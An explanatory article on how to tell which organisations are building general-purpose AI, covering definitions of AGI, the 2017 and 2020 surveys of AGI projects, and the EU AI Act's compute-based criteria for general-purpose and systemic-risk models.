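# Which organisations are building general-purpose AI, and how to tell them from specialised laboratories

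## What general-purpose AI is and three ways to tell who is building it

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. Specialised AI, also known as narrow AI, does one task or works in one field, such as transcribing speech or forecasting the weather. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on general-purpose models. Many organisations now train models or adapt models that others have trained, and people disagree about which of them are building general-purpose AI. They disagree partly because they define the term differently and partly because they look at different evidence, such as what a company's founders promise, what model it has produced, or what its researchers work on.

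### A chess program and a language model

Stockfish, a free chess program, plays far better than any human and can do nothing else. It cannot even read a question in English about the opening it has just played. A large language model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to continue a passage. A single model can write computer code, translate a letter and discuss the likely causes of a rash. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, reports leading results in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and office work. The demonstrations include a circuit board, an American tax form and the search for a paediatrician.

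The breadth of general-purpose models did not make them masters of chess. Google wrote in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* (2025) that specialised engines would beat even the most capable general-purpose models of the time. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) ran more than 800 games with 13 language models. None beat Maia-1100, an engine that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. General-purpose models have improved since. Google reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that its Gemini 3 models played much better than the Gemini 2.5 generation, and stronger models have since been released.

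The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls AI general-purpose if it can perform a variety of tasks, and narrow if its designers meant it for one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. It counts AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such a model to other jobs, such as predicting which proteins will interact. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Google DeepMind, cites an earlier AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo as systems that are superhuman in a single domain.

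So the same family of programs can be classed as general-purpose or specialised, depending on whether one counts tasks or fields. Counting fields works better for sorting organisations. If we counted tasks, nearly every laboratory with a flexible model of proteins or molecules would qualify as building general-purpose AI, and the term would no longer help tell organisations apart.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) objects to counting fields, arguing that calling a language model narrow because it "only does language" stretches the idea of a single domain until it means nothing. The book proposes asking instead whether a system adapts by itself when circumstances change. If people have to adjust it, it is narrow, and by that standard most of today's large models are narrow too. This test may be useful for judging a machine, but it is of little help in telling organisations apart,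 because it classes both Stockfish and a language model as narrow.

### AGI, superintelligence and the difference between breadth and level

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can reason across a wide range of domains at human level or above. The term began as a claim about breadth. According to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested it in the early 2000s for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel and others. They wanted a name for systems that would handle many kinds of problem, unlike the machine learning of the time, which could do only the one thing its makers had trained it for. (A graduate student, Mark Gubrud, had used the phrase in 1997, but few people noticed.)

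Human-level ability later became the dominant standard, but companies define it differently. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares several definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", whereas Google's definition refers to matching humans at "most cognitive tasks". A machine could plausibly meet one definition and fail the other. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks.

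Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human intelligence. Genewein and colleagues apply the term only to AI that would reliably outperform, in virtually every field, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

An AI system's generality, meaning how many things it can do, is separate from its performance, meaning how well it does them. Musser's September 2026 article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes the pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general but barely articulate. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published "Levels of AGI", a grid that rates systems on both performance and generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid. It places AlphaGo and Deep Blue, IBM's chess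 computer of the 1990s, among narrow systems that perform at the level of the top one per cent of skilled adults, and shows that no general system had yet reached that level. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel have since objected that the grid allows only two values for generality, and that they propose five. AlphaFold shows why their objection is reasonable.

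A model can therefore be general long before it reaches human level. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits cognition into ten areas worth ten points each and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27 out of 100, with zero for on-the-spot reasoning, for storing long-term memories, and for processing images and sound. Yet it could write essays, answer questions on law and chemistry and produce working code, and nobody would have called it specialised. GPT-5 scored 57 in 2025, and today's models are well beyond both.

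In a total score, strong areas can make up for one where a system scores almost nothing. Roughly for this reason, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) keep their own ten faculties separate in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They propose comparing a system with a broad sample of adults on each faculty and reporting ten percentiles, which would reveal that a system had almost no memory even if it was strong at mathematics.

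There is still no agreement on when to say that AGI exists. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Whether they were right depends on the definition of AGI. Astra is a general-purpose model whichever definition is used, which is a good reason to ask about general-purpose models first.

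### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network made of many layers of simple calculating units. Connections carry numbers from one layer to the next, and each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts these weights, and a large model has many billions of them.

The first and broadest stage is pretraining. The developer gathers a huge collection of text, often with images and sound, and removes duplicates and harmful material. The model then predicts the next word in passage after passage, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time to make the correct word more likely. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

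Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, argues that guessing words is a special task because it can make a model general. To continue a chemistry textbook, a court judgment and a love letter equally well, a model has to learn a good deal of chemistry, law and human behaviour as well as grammar. On this view, the breadth comes from the data and the task, and the developer does not have to put in each skill by hand.

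Post-training then makes the pretrained model useful. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, based on people's preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Post-training can make a model better at many things at once, or specialise it in one field. Bengio and colleagues give the example of training a general-purpose model further on a large collection of radiological images. In the chess study, a smaller example, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small general model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and its play came close to that of much larger models.

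The stages differ greatly in cost. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. By contrast, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. An organisation that only fine-tunes can therefore be very small and still offer a product with very broad abilities.

Training compute is the usual measure of the effort behind a model. It is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), with each addition or multiplication of two numbers counting as one. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, or roughly a millionfold in total. A very large figure suggests that a laboratory has pretrained a broad model, but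 doesn't prove it, because a rich laboratory could use as much compute on a narrow one.

Access to the finished weights also matters. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and fine-tune it. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers send requests over the internet. Either way, a company that has never pretrained a model can sell a product that writes, translates and programs.

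### Three tests

The easiest evidence to collect is an organisation's **stated goal**, which is what it or its leaders publicly say it is trying to build. DeepMind's founders put AGI on the front page of their business plan in 2010, as Kahn recounts, and OpenAI made it an explicit mission five years later. Surveys that counted AGI projects in 2017 and 2020 relied heavily on such statements. Stated goals are also the only evidence about a laboratory that has not yet made anything.

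Claims to be building AGI are easy to make, however, and the organisations that make them have their own interests. Fletcher and Khan argue that a company's definition of AGI steers attention towards what the company already does well. The definition can also have financial consequences. A 2023 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models did not then extend to AGI, so both firms had commercial reasons to care when it was declared, whatever the systems could do. The test would also miss a company that trained a very broad model but never mentioned AGI.

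More reliable evidence is **the model an organisation has trained**, judged by whether it can do a wide range of distinct tasks and whether the organisation pretrained it or started from someone else's weights. The European Union's AI Act, which places duties on providers of general-purpose models, takes an approach of this kind. Outsiders can check a released model but not one that a company keeps for its own use, and the difference in capability can be large. Within days of the AGI claims about Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and AGI Society notes that it came from an internal model more capable than Astra. A finished model also shows what an organisation could do when training began, which may be a poor guide to what it is attempting now.

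An organisation's **working priority** is what it currently spends its staff, money and computing power on. This is probably the best guide to what it will produce next, but also the hardest to observe. Few companies publish how they divide their chips between research teams, so outsiders have to infer the priority from research papers, job advertisements, financial filings and what employees tell journalists, and a reorganisation can make their conclusions out of date.

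### An invented company

Suppose a company called Corvane has 100 researchers. Its chief executive tells every audience that Corvane will build AGI within five years. Its only product marks possible tumours on chest X-rays, using a model that Corvane trained solely on X-rays. Fifteen researchers maintain that product, seventy adapt an open-weight language model that another company pretrained, and fifteen work on new training methods.

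Corvane is an AGI company by its stated goal, but a specialised medical firm by the model it has trained, because the X-ray reader cannot write a sentence. Its working priority is harder to judge, and the number of people working on the language model does not settle it. If the seventy are teaching the model to draft letters for hospitals, Corvane is a specialised company that builds on general-purpose AI. If they are running large-scale reinforcement learning across programming, mathematics and law to make the model more capable in general, they are doing much the same work as the post-training teams at a leading laboratory, which makes the chief executive's promise more credible.

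Suppose next that Corvane releases the adapted language model under its own name. The model is general, but the other company did nearly all of the training, measured by compute. Whether Corvane has "trained a general-purpose model" depends on how much further training a company must do before the model counts as its own. A lawmaker may have to set a threshold. Anyone else can report that the model is general and that Corvane did not pretrain it.

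The evidence that matters most depends on why someone is asking. A regulator concerned with products on sale today needs to know about the model. Someone worried about what Corvane might build by 2030 should care more about the seventy researchers and the chips they use, and give some weight to the speeches, because founders are sometimes sincere about their plans.

Organisations can be hard to classify for different reasons. A few large companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the leading general-purpose models, while others, such as Meta, develop AI alongside a much older business. Some firms concentrate on mathematics or programming, fields in which general-purpose models have become very strong. Others, such as the maker of the programming tool Cursor, serve a single trade. There are also "neolabs", the press's name for recent, research-led startups that raised large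 sums before they had much of a product. South Korea, Switzerland and the European Union have national or multinational programmes.

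## Counting AGI projects by what they say: the 2017 and 2020 surveys

The most thorough attempts to list everyone building AGI came from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank that studies threats to civilisation as a whole. Its director, Seth Baum, worked alone on *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), which identified 45 projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) searched more widely and identified 72. Much of the earlier writing about the dangers of AGI was theoretical, and the surveys added some facts. Anyone who proposes a treaty or a safety review board, for example, needs to know which countries and institutions it would have to cover.

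### How a project got onto the list

Both surveys used only public information, such as research papers, project websites and press articles. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Baum worked through 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* and seven years of AGI conference papers, and ran keyword searches. In 2020 the team added suggestions from readers and searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

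A project could qualify for the lists by describing itself as an AGI project, or by doing research towards something that people regard as AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence, whether or not it used those words.

The surveys defined AGI by its breadth and did not require human-level ability. They also counted computer simulations of whole brains, on the grounds that a working copy of a brain would have general intelligence. This put the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain among the four largest projects in 2020, alongside DeepMind and OpenAI. The Human Brain Project was a European consortium for neuroscience and brain simulation, to which the European Commission had committed $1 billion over ten years from 2013. Blue Brain, in Lausanne, was building a detailed digital reconstruction of a mouse brain. But Fitzgerald and colleagues left out the American government's BRAIN Initiative because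 it did basic neuroscience and was not trying to develop an AGI.

Fitzgerald and colleagues sorted the candidates into five categories:

- projects that had worked towards AGI at some point between 2018 and 2020, which make up the 72;
- projects that had done so between 2015 and 2017 but had since stopped, and about which the team had something new to record;
- other notable projects, such as work on AGI hardware or safety, and the AI groups of large technology companies;
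- projects that claimed to work on AGI but showed little sign of it;
- projects not worth describing.

A project counted as active if it showed any visible activity in the three-year window, such as a paper or a blog post. Uber AI Labs is among the 72, even though Uber had already shut it down during the pandemic.

The team then recorded seven attributes of each project: type of institution, whether its code was public, military connections, country, stated goals, attention to safety, and size. "Stated goals" meant the intended purpose of the AGI, such as benefiting humanity or advancing knowledge. The team counted only explicit statements by the project and its members, gave most weight to statements by its leaders, and ignored statements by a parent company.

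This kept guesswork to a minimum, but it had the odd result that only three of the 45 projects at for-profit companies had profit as a stated goal. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that the true number may be higher, since several others plainly hoped to sell AGI as a product. Even explicit statements needed interpreting. DeepMind named climate change as a problem AI could help with, which might express concern for people, nature or both. The team recorded the goal as humanitarian because DeepMind had been talking about helping humanity.

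### 45, 70 or 72 projects

The field hardly grew between 2017 and 2020, although the surveys' totals rose by 60 per cent, from 45 to 72. Twelve of Baum's 45 projects were inactive by 2020, which left 33. The wider 2020 search found 39 more, but 24 of those had already been active in 2017 and Baum had missed them. He had also missed a small project called BasicAI, which had since stopped. Adding these 25 missed projects to the original 45 gives a corrected 2017 total of 70. Of those, 57 were still active in 2020, and 15 new projects had joined them.

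Most of the apparent growth came from searching new sources. Of the 39 additions, 14 came from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub and one from a reader's suggestion. Without these 26, the 2020 list would have had 46 entries, one more than in 2017.

The search also affected what kind of field the surveys appeared to describe. All the figures below use the 2020 rules for recording attributes.

| | Found in 2017 | Active in 2017, after the wider search | Active in 2020 |
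|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| At least partly in a private corporation | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| At least partly in an academic institution | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Small (roughly five full-time staff or fewer) | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Large (roughly 50 or more) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Companies already had more AGI projects than universities in 2017, but Baum's list didn't show this because his sources leaned towards academic literature, whereas a search of a company database naturally finds companies. The two published lists therefore make it look as though companies overtook universities between 2017 and 2020. Some of the shift does seem to be real, since the number of academic projects, counted on a consistent basis, fell from 21 to 15, mostly because the people leading them retired or moved to other work.

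The number of large projects did not change. Nearly all the additions were small. The largest projects had teams of more than 100, while some of the smallest appear to have been one person's hobby, so the total of 72 counts DeepMind and a hobbyist equally. The short list of the largest projects is far more useful than the total for finding out who might build a general system, and Baum had already identified those projects in 2017.

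Fitzgerald and colleagues describe their count of 72 as a lower bound. Six of the projects active in 2017 had no public presence until later, so perhaps half a dozen were also hidden in 2020. The team searched mainly in English and would not have found secret military programmes. They also concede that much of the work involved interpretation. When they revisited the projects from the 2017 survey, they changed 46 recorded details, and fewer than half of those changes reflected something new about the project. Most of the others came from revised rules or corrected mistakes.

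### The deep-learning rule

Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that worked only on deep learning (training many-layered neural networks, such as language models) and related techniques, unless those projects explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. This rule did more than any other to determine which organisations appeared.

Other kinds of research did not face this requirement. Soar, for example, is a cognitive architecture, a program that models the overall structure of a mind. It began in 1981, and John Laird leads it at the University of Michigan. An architecture this broad is an attempt at general intelligence by design, so the work alone was enough to put Soar on the list. A deep-learning laboratory could do equally broad work and be left off if nobody there said they were pursuing AGI. The surveys therefore relied most on public statements in deep learning, the field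 that later produced general-purpose models.

There were good practical reasons for the rule. By 2020 so many groups used deep learning that a small team could not examine each one. Most worked on narrow problems, and including them all would have obscured the rest and shown only that deep learning was popular. Looking for a declared interest in AGI was an easy way to find the groups with broader aims, and it found both DeepMind and OpenAI.

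The rule also reflected a scientific disagreement. Some researchers thought deep learning could grow into AGI, while others thought it had fundamental limits and that AGI would need different algorithms. Peter Voss, who led AGi3, one of the 72 projects, was still sceptical of deep learning three years after the survey. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) argued that purely statistical approaches were unlikely to lead to AGI and that work aimed directly at it had attracted too little money.

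Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote that if AGI could come from deep learning, the landscape would look "substantially different from the picture painted in this paper", and they named this as an important question for future research. Deep learning has led to general-purpose AI, whether or not it has led to AGI, and a list of who was building general-purpose AI in 2020 would have needed a different rule for inclusion.

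### Borderline cases

The team published a short reason for each notable exclusion, so readers can check how they applied their criteria. They looked carefully for AGI projects at seven large companies (Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter) and found none.

Google had two major AI groups at the time, DeepMind and Google Brain, but only DeepMind was on the list. Although Google Brain's researchers had worked with DeepMind on AGI, the group was left out as "Not sufficiently focused on AGI" because its main work was machine learning more generally.

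That was a reasonable description of Google Brain, but it would also have fitted several groups that did get in. A sentence or two could decide whether a large laboratory with a mixture of projects was included. Microsoft Research AI made the list although, according to the survey, much of its work had no specific connection with AGI. Its website did mention developing "a more general, flexible artificial intelligence". Baidu Research qualified because of a claim it had made in 2018, though AGI no longer seemed to be a significant theme there. Tencent AI Lab's website did not mention AGI, but the lab qualified because Tencent had said that a program that beat top players of a video game would help it advance towards AGI.

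The team left out Einstein, the AI project of the business-software company Salesforce. Its chief scientist, Richard Socher, reportedly wanted to build AGI, but the team found no sign that Einstein was working on it. Leaving it out seems right, because a scientist's long-term hopes are weak evidence of what the employer is funding.

Salesforce's exclusion is harder to reconcile with the inclusion of Astrum, a small Canadian company founded in 2019 and "dedicated to making AGI a reality within the next decade". Astrum's founder had since taken a job elsewhere, which may have left it with no full-time employees. Astrum qualified because AGI was its declared purpose as an organisation, whereas at Salesforce it was one man's aspiration. That distinction makes sense for a record of stated goals, but it helps little in working out who might build AGI.

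Covariant, a robotics company, said it was building "universal AI" that would let robots see, reason and act, and one of its founders spoke of the challenge of building "general AI for robotics". The team decided there was not enough information to call this AGI research, yet they listed Olbrain, an Indian company whose aim was AGI for robotics. The two descriptions are very close, and Olbrain's choice of words probably helped it get listed.

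Fitzgerald and colleagues also set aside 39 projects (unrelated to the 39 additions) that associated themselves with AGI but showed little or no work on it. Most were small entries on Crunchbase or GitHub. They included a draughts-playing program and a simple chatbot, both tagged as AGI by their creators. One company advertised an investment platform that used artificial general intelligence, but its website did not work. The team suspected that some of the people behind these projects were using the term to attract attention, such as from search engines. There was about one such project for every two on the main list, so the label alone was poor evidence of AGI work even in 2020.

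### What happened to the projects, and to Google Brain

The omission of Google Brain looks much more serious in hindsight. In 2017, the year of Baum's survey, eight researchers, several of them at Google Brain, published the transformer, a neural-network design that weighs each word of a passage against the others to determine which are relevant. Almost all of today's leading language models use the transformer or something derived from it. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) for the oil and gas industry*, a 2024 review, treats Google's unveiling of the transformer as a landmark on the way to AGI.

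Yet the surveyors could hardly have predicted this from the group's goals or its daily work. The transformer paper was mainly about machine translation, a specialised task. The goal was to translate English into German and French more accurately and with less training, and the design turned out to suit almost any kind of text. So the surveyors may well have judged Google Brain's priorities fairly and still missed the group whose work mattered most. Generality came from a method developed for a narrower purpose, which a survey of intentions would not detect.

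In 2023 Google merged DeepMind, which the survey had counted as an AGI project, with Google Brain, which it had not, to form Google DeepMind. Zoubin Ghahramani, a co-founder of the company that became Uber AI Labs, had earlier joined Google Brain around the time Uber closed the laboratory. By the survey's definition he had left AGI research, but Google Brain had far more influence on general-purpose AI than Uber AI Labs did.

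The deep-learning rule soon became outdated for another reason. In June 2020, just as the team began collecting data, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each. OpenAI was already on the list because it said it was building AGI. From then on, observers could also judge a laboratory by whether its model was general, whatever the laboratory said.

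Two of the four largest of the 72 projects, OpenAI and DeepMind (now part of Google DeepMind), train some of the leading general-purpose models. The other two ended without producing a general-purpose model. The Human Brain Project's funding ran out in 2023, and Blue Brain closed in 2024. Vicarious, a robotics company that was among the next largest projects, planned to automate more and more tasks until it reached AGI. Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, bought it in 2022.

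Several smaller projects had given dates for reaching their goals. Pei Wang of Temple University suggested in 2011 that his reasoning system, NARS, might reach human-level AI by 2021. ORBAI, an American company with a few staff, intended to reach AGI by 2025, but neither project succeeded by its date. These are only a few cases out of 72, but they suggest that a stated goal means much more when the organisation also has money, staff and a method that improves as both increase. Even then, success is not guaranteed, as the brain projects show.

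### Shorter lists since 2020

Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise on the same scale. *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021), which sets out the method behind another of the listed projects, repeats the 2020 figure as "at least 72" and notes that the number had barely changed since 2017.

Meanwhile, more of the companies with the most capable models declared an interest in AGI. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) remarks that some leading companies had recently become more explicit that AGI was their ultimate goal. In 2020, such a declaration could distinguish DeepMind from the many groups doing deep learning, but it is less useful for telling apart companies that all make it.

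The nearest later equivalent is *Who's Involved?*, by Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. It names eight companies as having explicitly said they intend to develop AGI: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Zhipu AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The page is undated, but the models it mentions are from around early 2025. It does not try to cover universities or small firms, and all eight companies work with deep learning.

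Alibaba shows how quickly a classification can go out of date. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues found five Alibaba laboratories working on areas such as speech, vision and city management, but no sign of work on AGI. Aguirre later quoted the company's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as confident that better models and more computing power would "propel us closer to achieving AGI". By then Alibaba was also training general-purpose models called Qwen.

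Anthropic is harder to classify by what it says. Aguirre notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI and speaks instead of "powerful AI", and that he "did not explicitly say that he wants to build it". The heading of Aguirre's own list should therefore exclude Anthropic. But *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a study of how to regulate the most capable AI, names Anthropic among the developers that describe their goal as building AGI, and cites the company's 2023 statement of its views on safety. Whatever term its chief executive uses, Anthropic belongs on any list of organisations building general-purpose AI, because Claude is a general-purpose model.

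Recent studies have tended to start from products or models instead. Fletcher and Khan take ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as their "critical pathways" to AGI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses a hand-compiled dataset to track notable models and the countries they come from. It too describes its data as incomplete, "not a census of all AI models".

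## Classifying by the model: the European Union's test

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI by the model and places duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whether or not they mention AGI. Companies therefore need to know whether they have made such a model, and a careless mistake can lead to a fine. The Act became law in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

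Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many other systems or applications. The article mentions self-supervised training, in which the correct answers come from the data itself, as in pretraining, but a model trained in another way can still qualify. A model can qualify whether the developer sells it, rents out access or gives it away. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

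The Act's definition does not specify how many tasks make a "wide range" or how well a model must do them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules and published its interpretation in July 2025 as *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. According to the guidelines, general-purpose models vary too much for a precise list of the tasks they must perform, so the Commission looked for something simpler to check. Its interpretation does not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

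### A number that companies can check

Under the guidelines, a model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can either generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission calls this an "indicative criterion".

The idea of using compute came from a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act. The recital suggests that a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and has learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision. A rule based directly on this would need separate thresholds for model size and amount of data. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so a single threshold can cover both, and developers can estimate compute fairly easily. The European Commission concedes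 that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and may use benchmarks (standard tests of ability) in future.

Compute alone would not separate a language model from a very large weather model, so the criterion also depends on what a model produces. The Commission argues that a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Computer code counts as text. Image and video generators usually have fewer uses, but the Commission included them because they can produce such varied pictures.

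### Estimating training compute

For many language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words into which a developer splits text before training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. When the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights then takes about twice as much work, or four more operations.

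Training a model with one billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × 10⁹ × 17 × 10¹², or about 1.02 × 10²³ FLOP, just over the threshold. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on the same text would take about 10²⁵ FLOP.

The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. A developer can also work from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Estimates need only be accurate to within 30 per cent. The European Commission uses the hardware method for an unnamed language model whose training took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Assuming that the chips ran at half their top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the training used about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, 1,000 such chips would pass 10²³ in less than two and a half days. The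 threshold is therefore very low for a leading laboratory, and a modest startup could cross it.

That language model is one of eight, each with roughly a billion parameters, that the Commission used to justify the threshold. Their estimated training compute ranges from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and two of them show that compute and size can classify a model differently. A model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens. Another has just 600 million parameters, fewer than the recital's billion, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens and exceeds the threshold, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

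In a public consultation in spring 2025, the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP. Academic groups and non-profit organisations had trained several of its reference models purely for research, using less than 10²³ FLOP. The Commission decided that these did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover, so it dropped them and raised the threshold tenfold. This was a sensible way to spare universities some paperwork, but it means the threshold depends partly on who the Commission thought should carry the burden, and does not mark the point at which a model becomes general.

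In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The guidelines also do not require the developer to count the compute used to train the stronger model, so the distilled model may be more capable than one would expect from its compute total.

### Large models that fall outside

The guidelines give eight examples of models that were trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, but are not general-purpose if they can do only the job they were built for.

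| What the model is built to do | Does it meet the criterion, according to the Commission? |
|---|---|
| Transcribe speech | Yes, because it generates text |
| Read text aloud | Yes, because it generates speech |
| Increase the resolution of images | Yes, because it generates images |
| Fill in missing parts of images | Yes, because it generates images |
| Compose music from written prompts and lyrics | Yes, because sung lyrics count as speech |
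| Produce sound effects | Yes, because it can generate speech, though of low quality |
| Play chess or video games | No |
| Model the weather or physical systems | No |

Six of the eight meet the criterion, but the Commission excludes them because each does only a narrow set of tasks. (The two image examples are odd, because they start from an image, whereas the criterion covers models that make images from text.) Conversely, a model below the threshold counts as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. In its answers to common questions, the Commission describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule".

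The final decision is therefore a judgement about generality, which the numbers were meant to make unnecessary. The Commission thought it impractical to list the tasks that a general-purpose model must perform, but someone still has to decide whether a particular model's tasks are few enough to be "narrow".

The criterion is still useful because it sets a default. A company with a large language model above the line will be treated as having a general-purpose model unless it can show otherwise, and a model like Claude or Gemini would clearly qualify. The Commission picked its examples to illustrate exceptions, so six out of eight doesn't measure how often the criterion goes wrong in practice. The criterion helps least with the models people are most likely to argue about. A transcription program is easy to classify because it does nothing else. A model built to write computer programs or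 mathematical proofs would be much harder to classify, since it generates text and has many uses within its field, and none of the Commission's examples deals with one.

### Systemic risk and the 10²⁵ threshold

The Act sets stricter rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it classifies as models "with systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that comes with the abilities of the most advanced models and could affect the whole EU market, for example by harming public health or security. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

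The legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. A company has two weeks to notify the European Commission once it knows that a model will cross this threshold, which may be well before training ends. It can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence. According to the Commission, a company cannot keep a model out of the category by pointing to safeguards it has added. The Commission can also place a model in the category even if its training used less compute.

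The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it, while the most advanced models keep improving. If the largest training runs keep growing at their recent rate, the threshold will cover more and more models that are well behind the leaders. The presumption will then be easier to rebut and a weaker sign of who is at the frontier.

The stricter category also covers only models that are already general-purpose, so a weather model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would fall outside it, however good its forecasts were. The Act thus treats breadth and level of ability separately, although it uses compute as a rough guide to both.

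### Providers and companies that adapt a model

The law classifies models rather than organisations. A company takes on duties for each general-purpose model it puts on the EU market, but it can also have models that are not general-purpose and don't carry these duties. Google has them because of Gemini, and a weather-forecasting model would not add to them.

A company with these duties is called a "provider", and it is not always the organisation that trained the model. In the European Commission's example, a company that has another firm develop a model and then places the model on the market is the provider. If a group of organisations has a model built for it, the provider is usually the group's coordinator.

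If a developer outside Europe clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU, but another company builds the model into a product and sells that product there, the second company should be considered the provider, even if it has never trained a model. A laboratory could spend its whole budget on training a general-purpose model and not be a provider, because it has not yet offered the model to anyone. Anyone using a list of providers to find out who is building general-purpose AI would therefore include the company selling the product and miss the laboratory.

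Corvane, the invented company described earlier, released its own version of another firm's language model. The Commission would normally treat a company that adapts a model in this way as a provider only if the adaptation used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

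Suppose Corvane started with a model that had 100 billion parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. If Corvane continues training the whole model, the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so only the number of tokens matters. It would have to train on more than 5.6 trillion tokens to become a provider. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each would use 10 million tokens, less than a millionth of the number used in the original training.

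Very few companies that build on other people's models will come close to the one-third threshold, and most of those that serve a single trade will not. The Commission accepts that few adaptations meet the test today and says it wrote the rule for the future, because adapters are using more compute. An adapter that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, unless the original model carried systemic risk, in which case the adapter also takes on the stricter duties.

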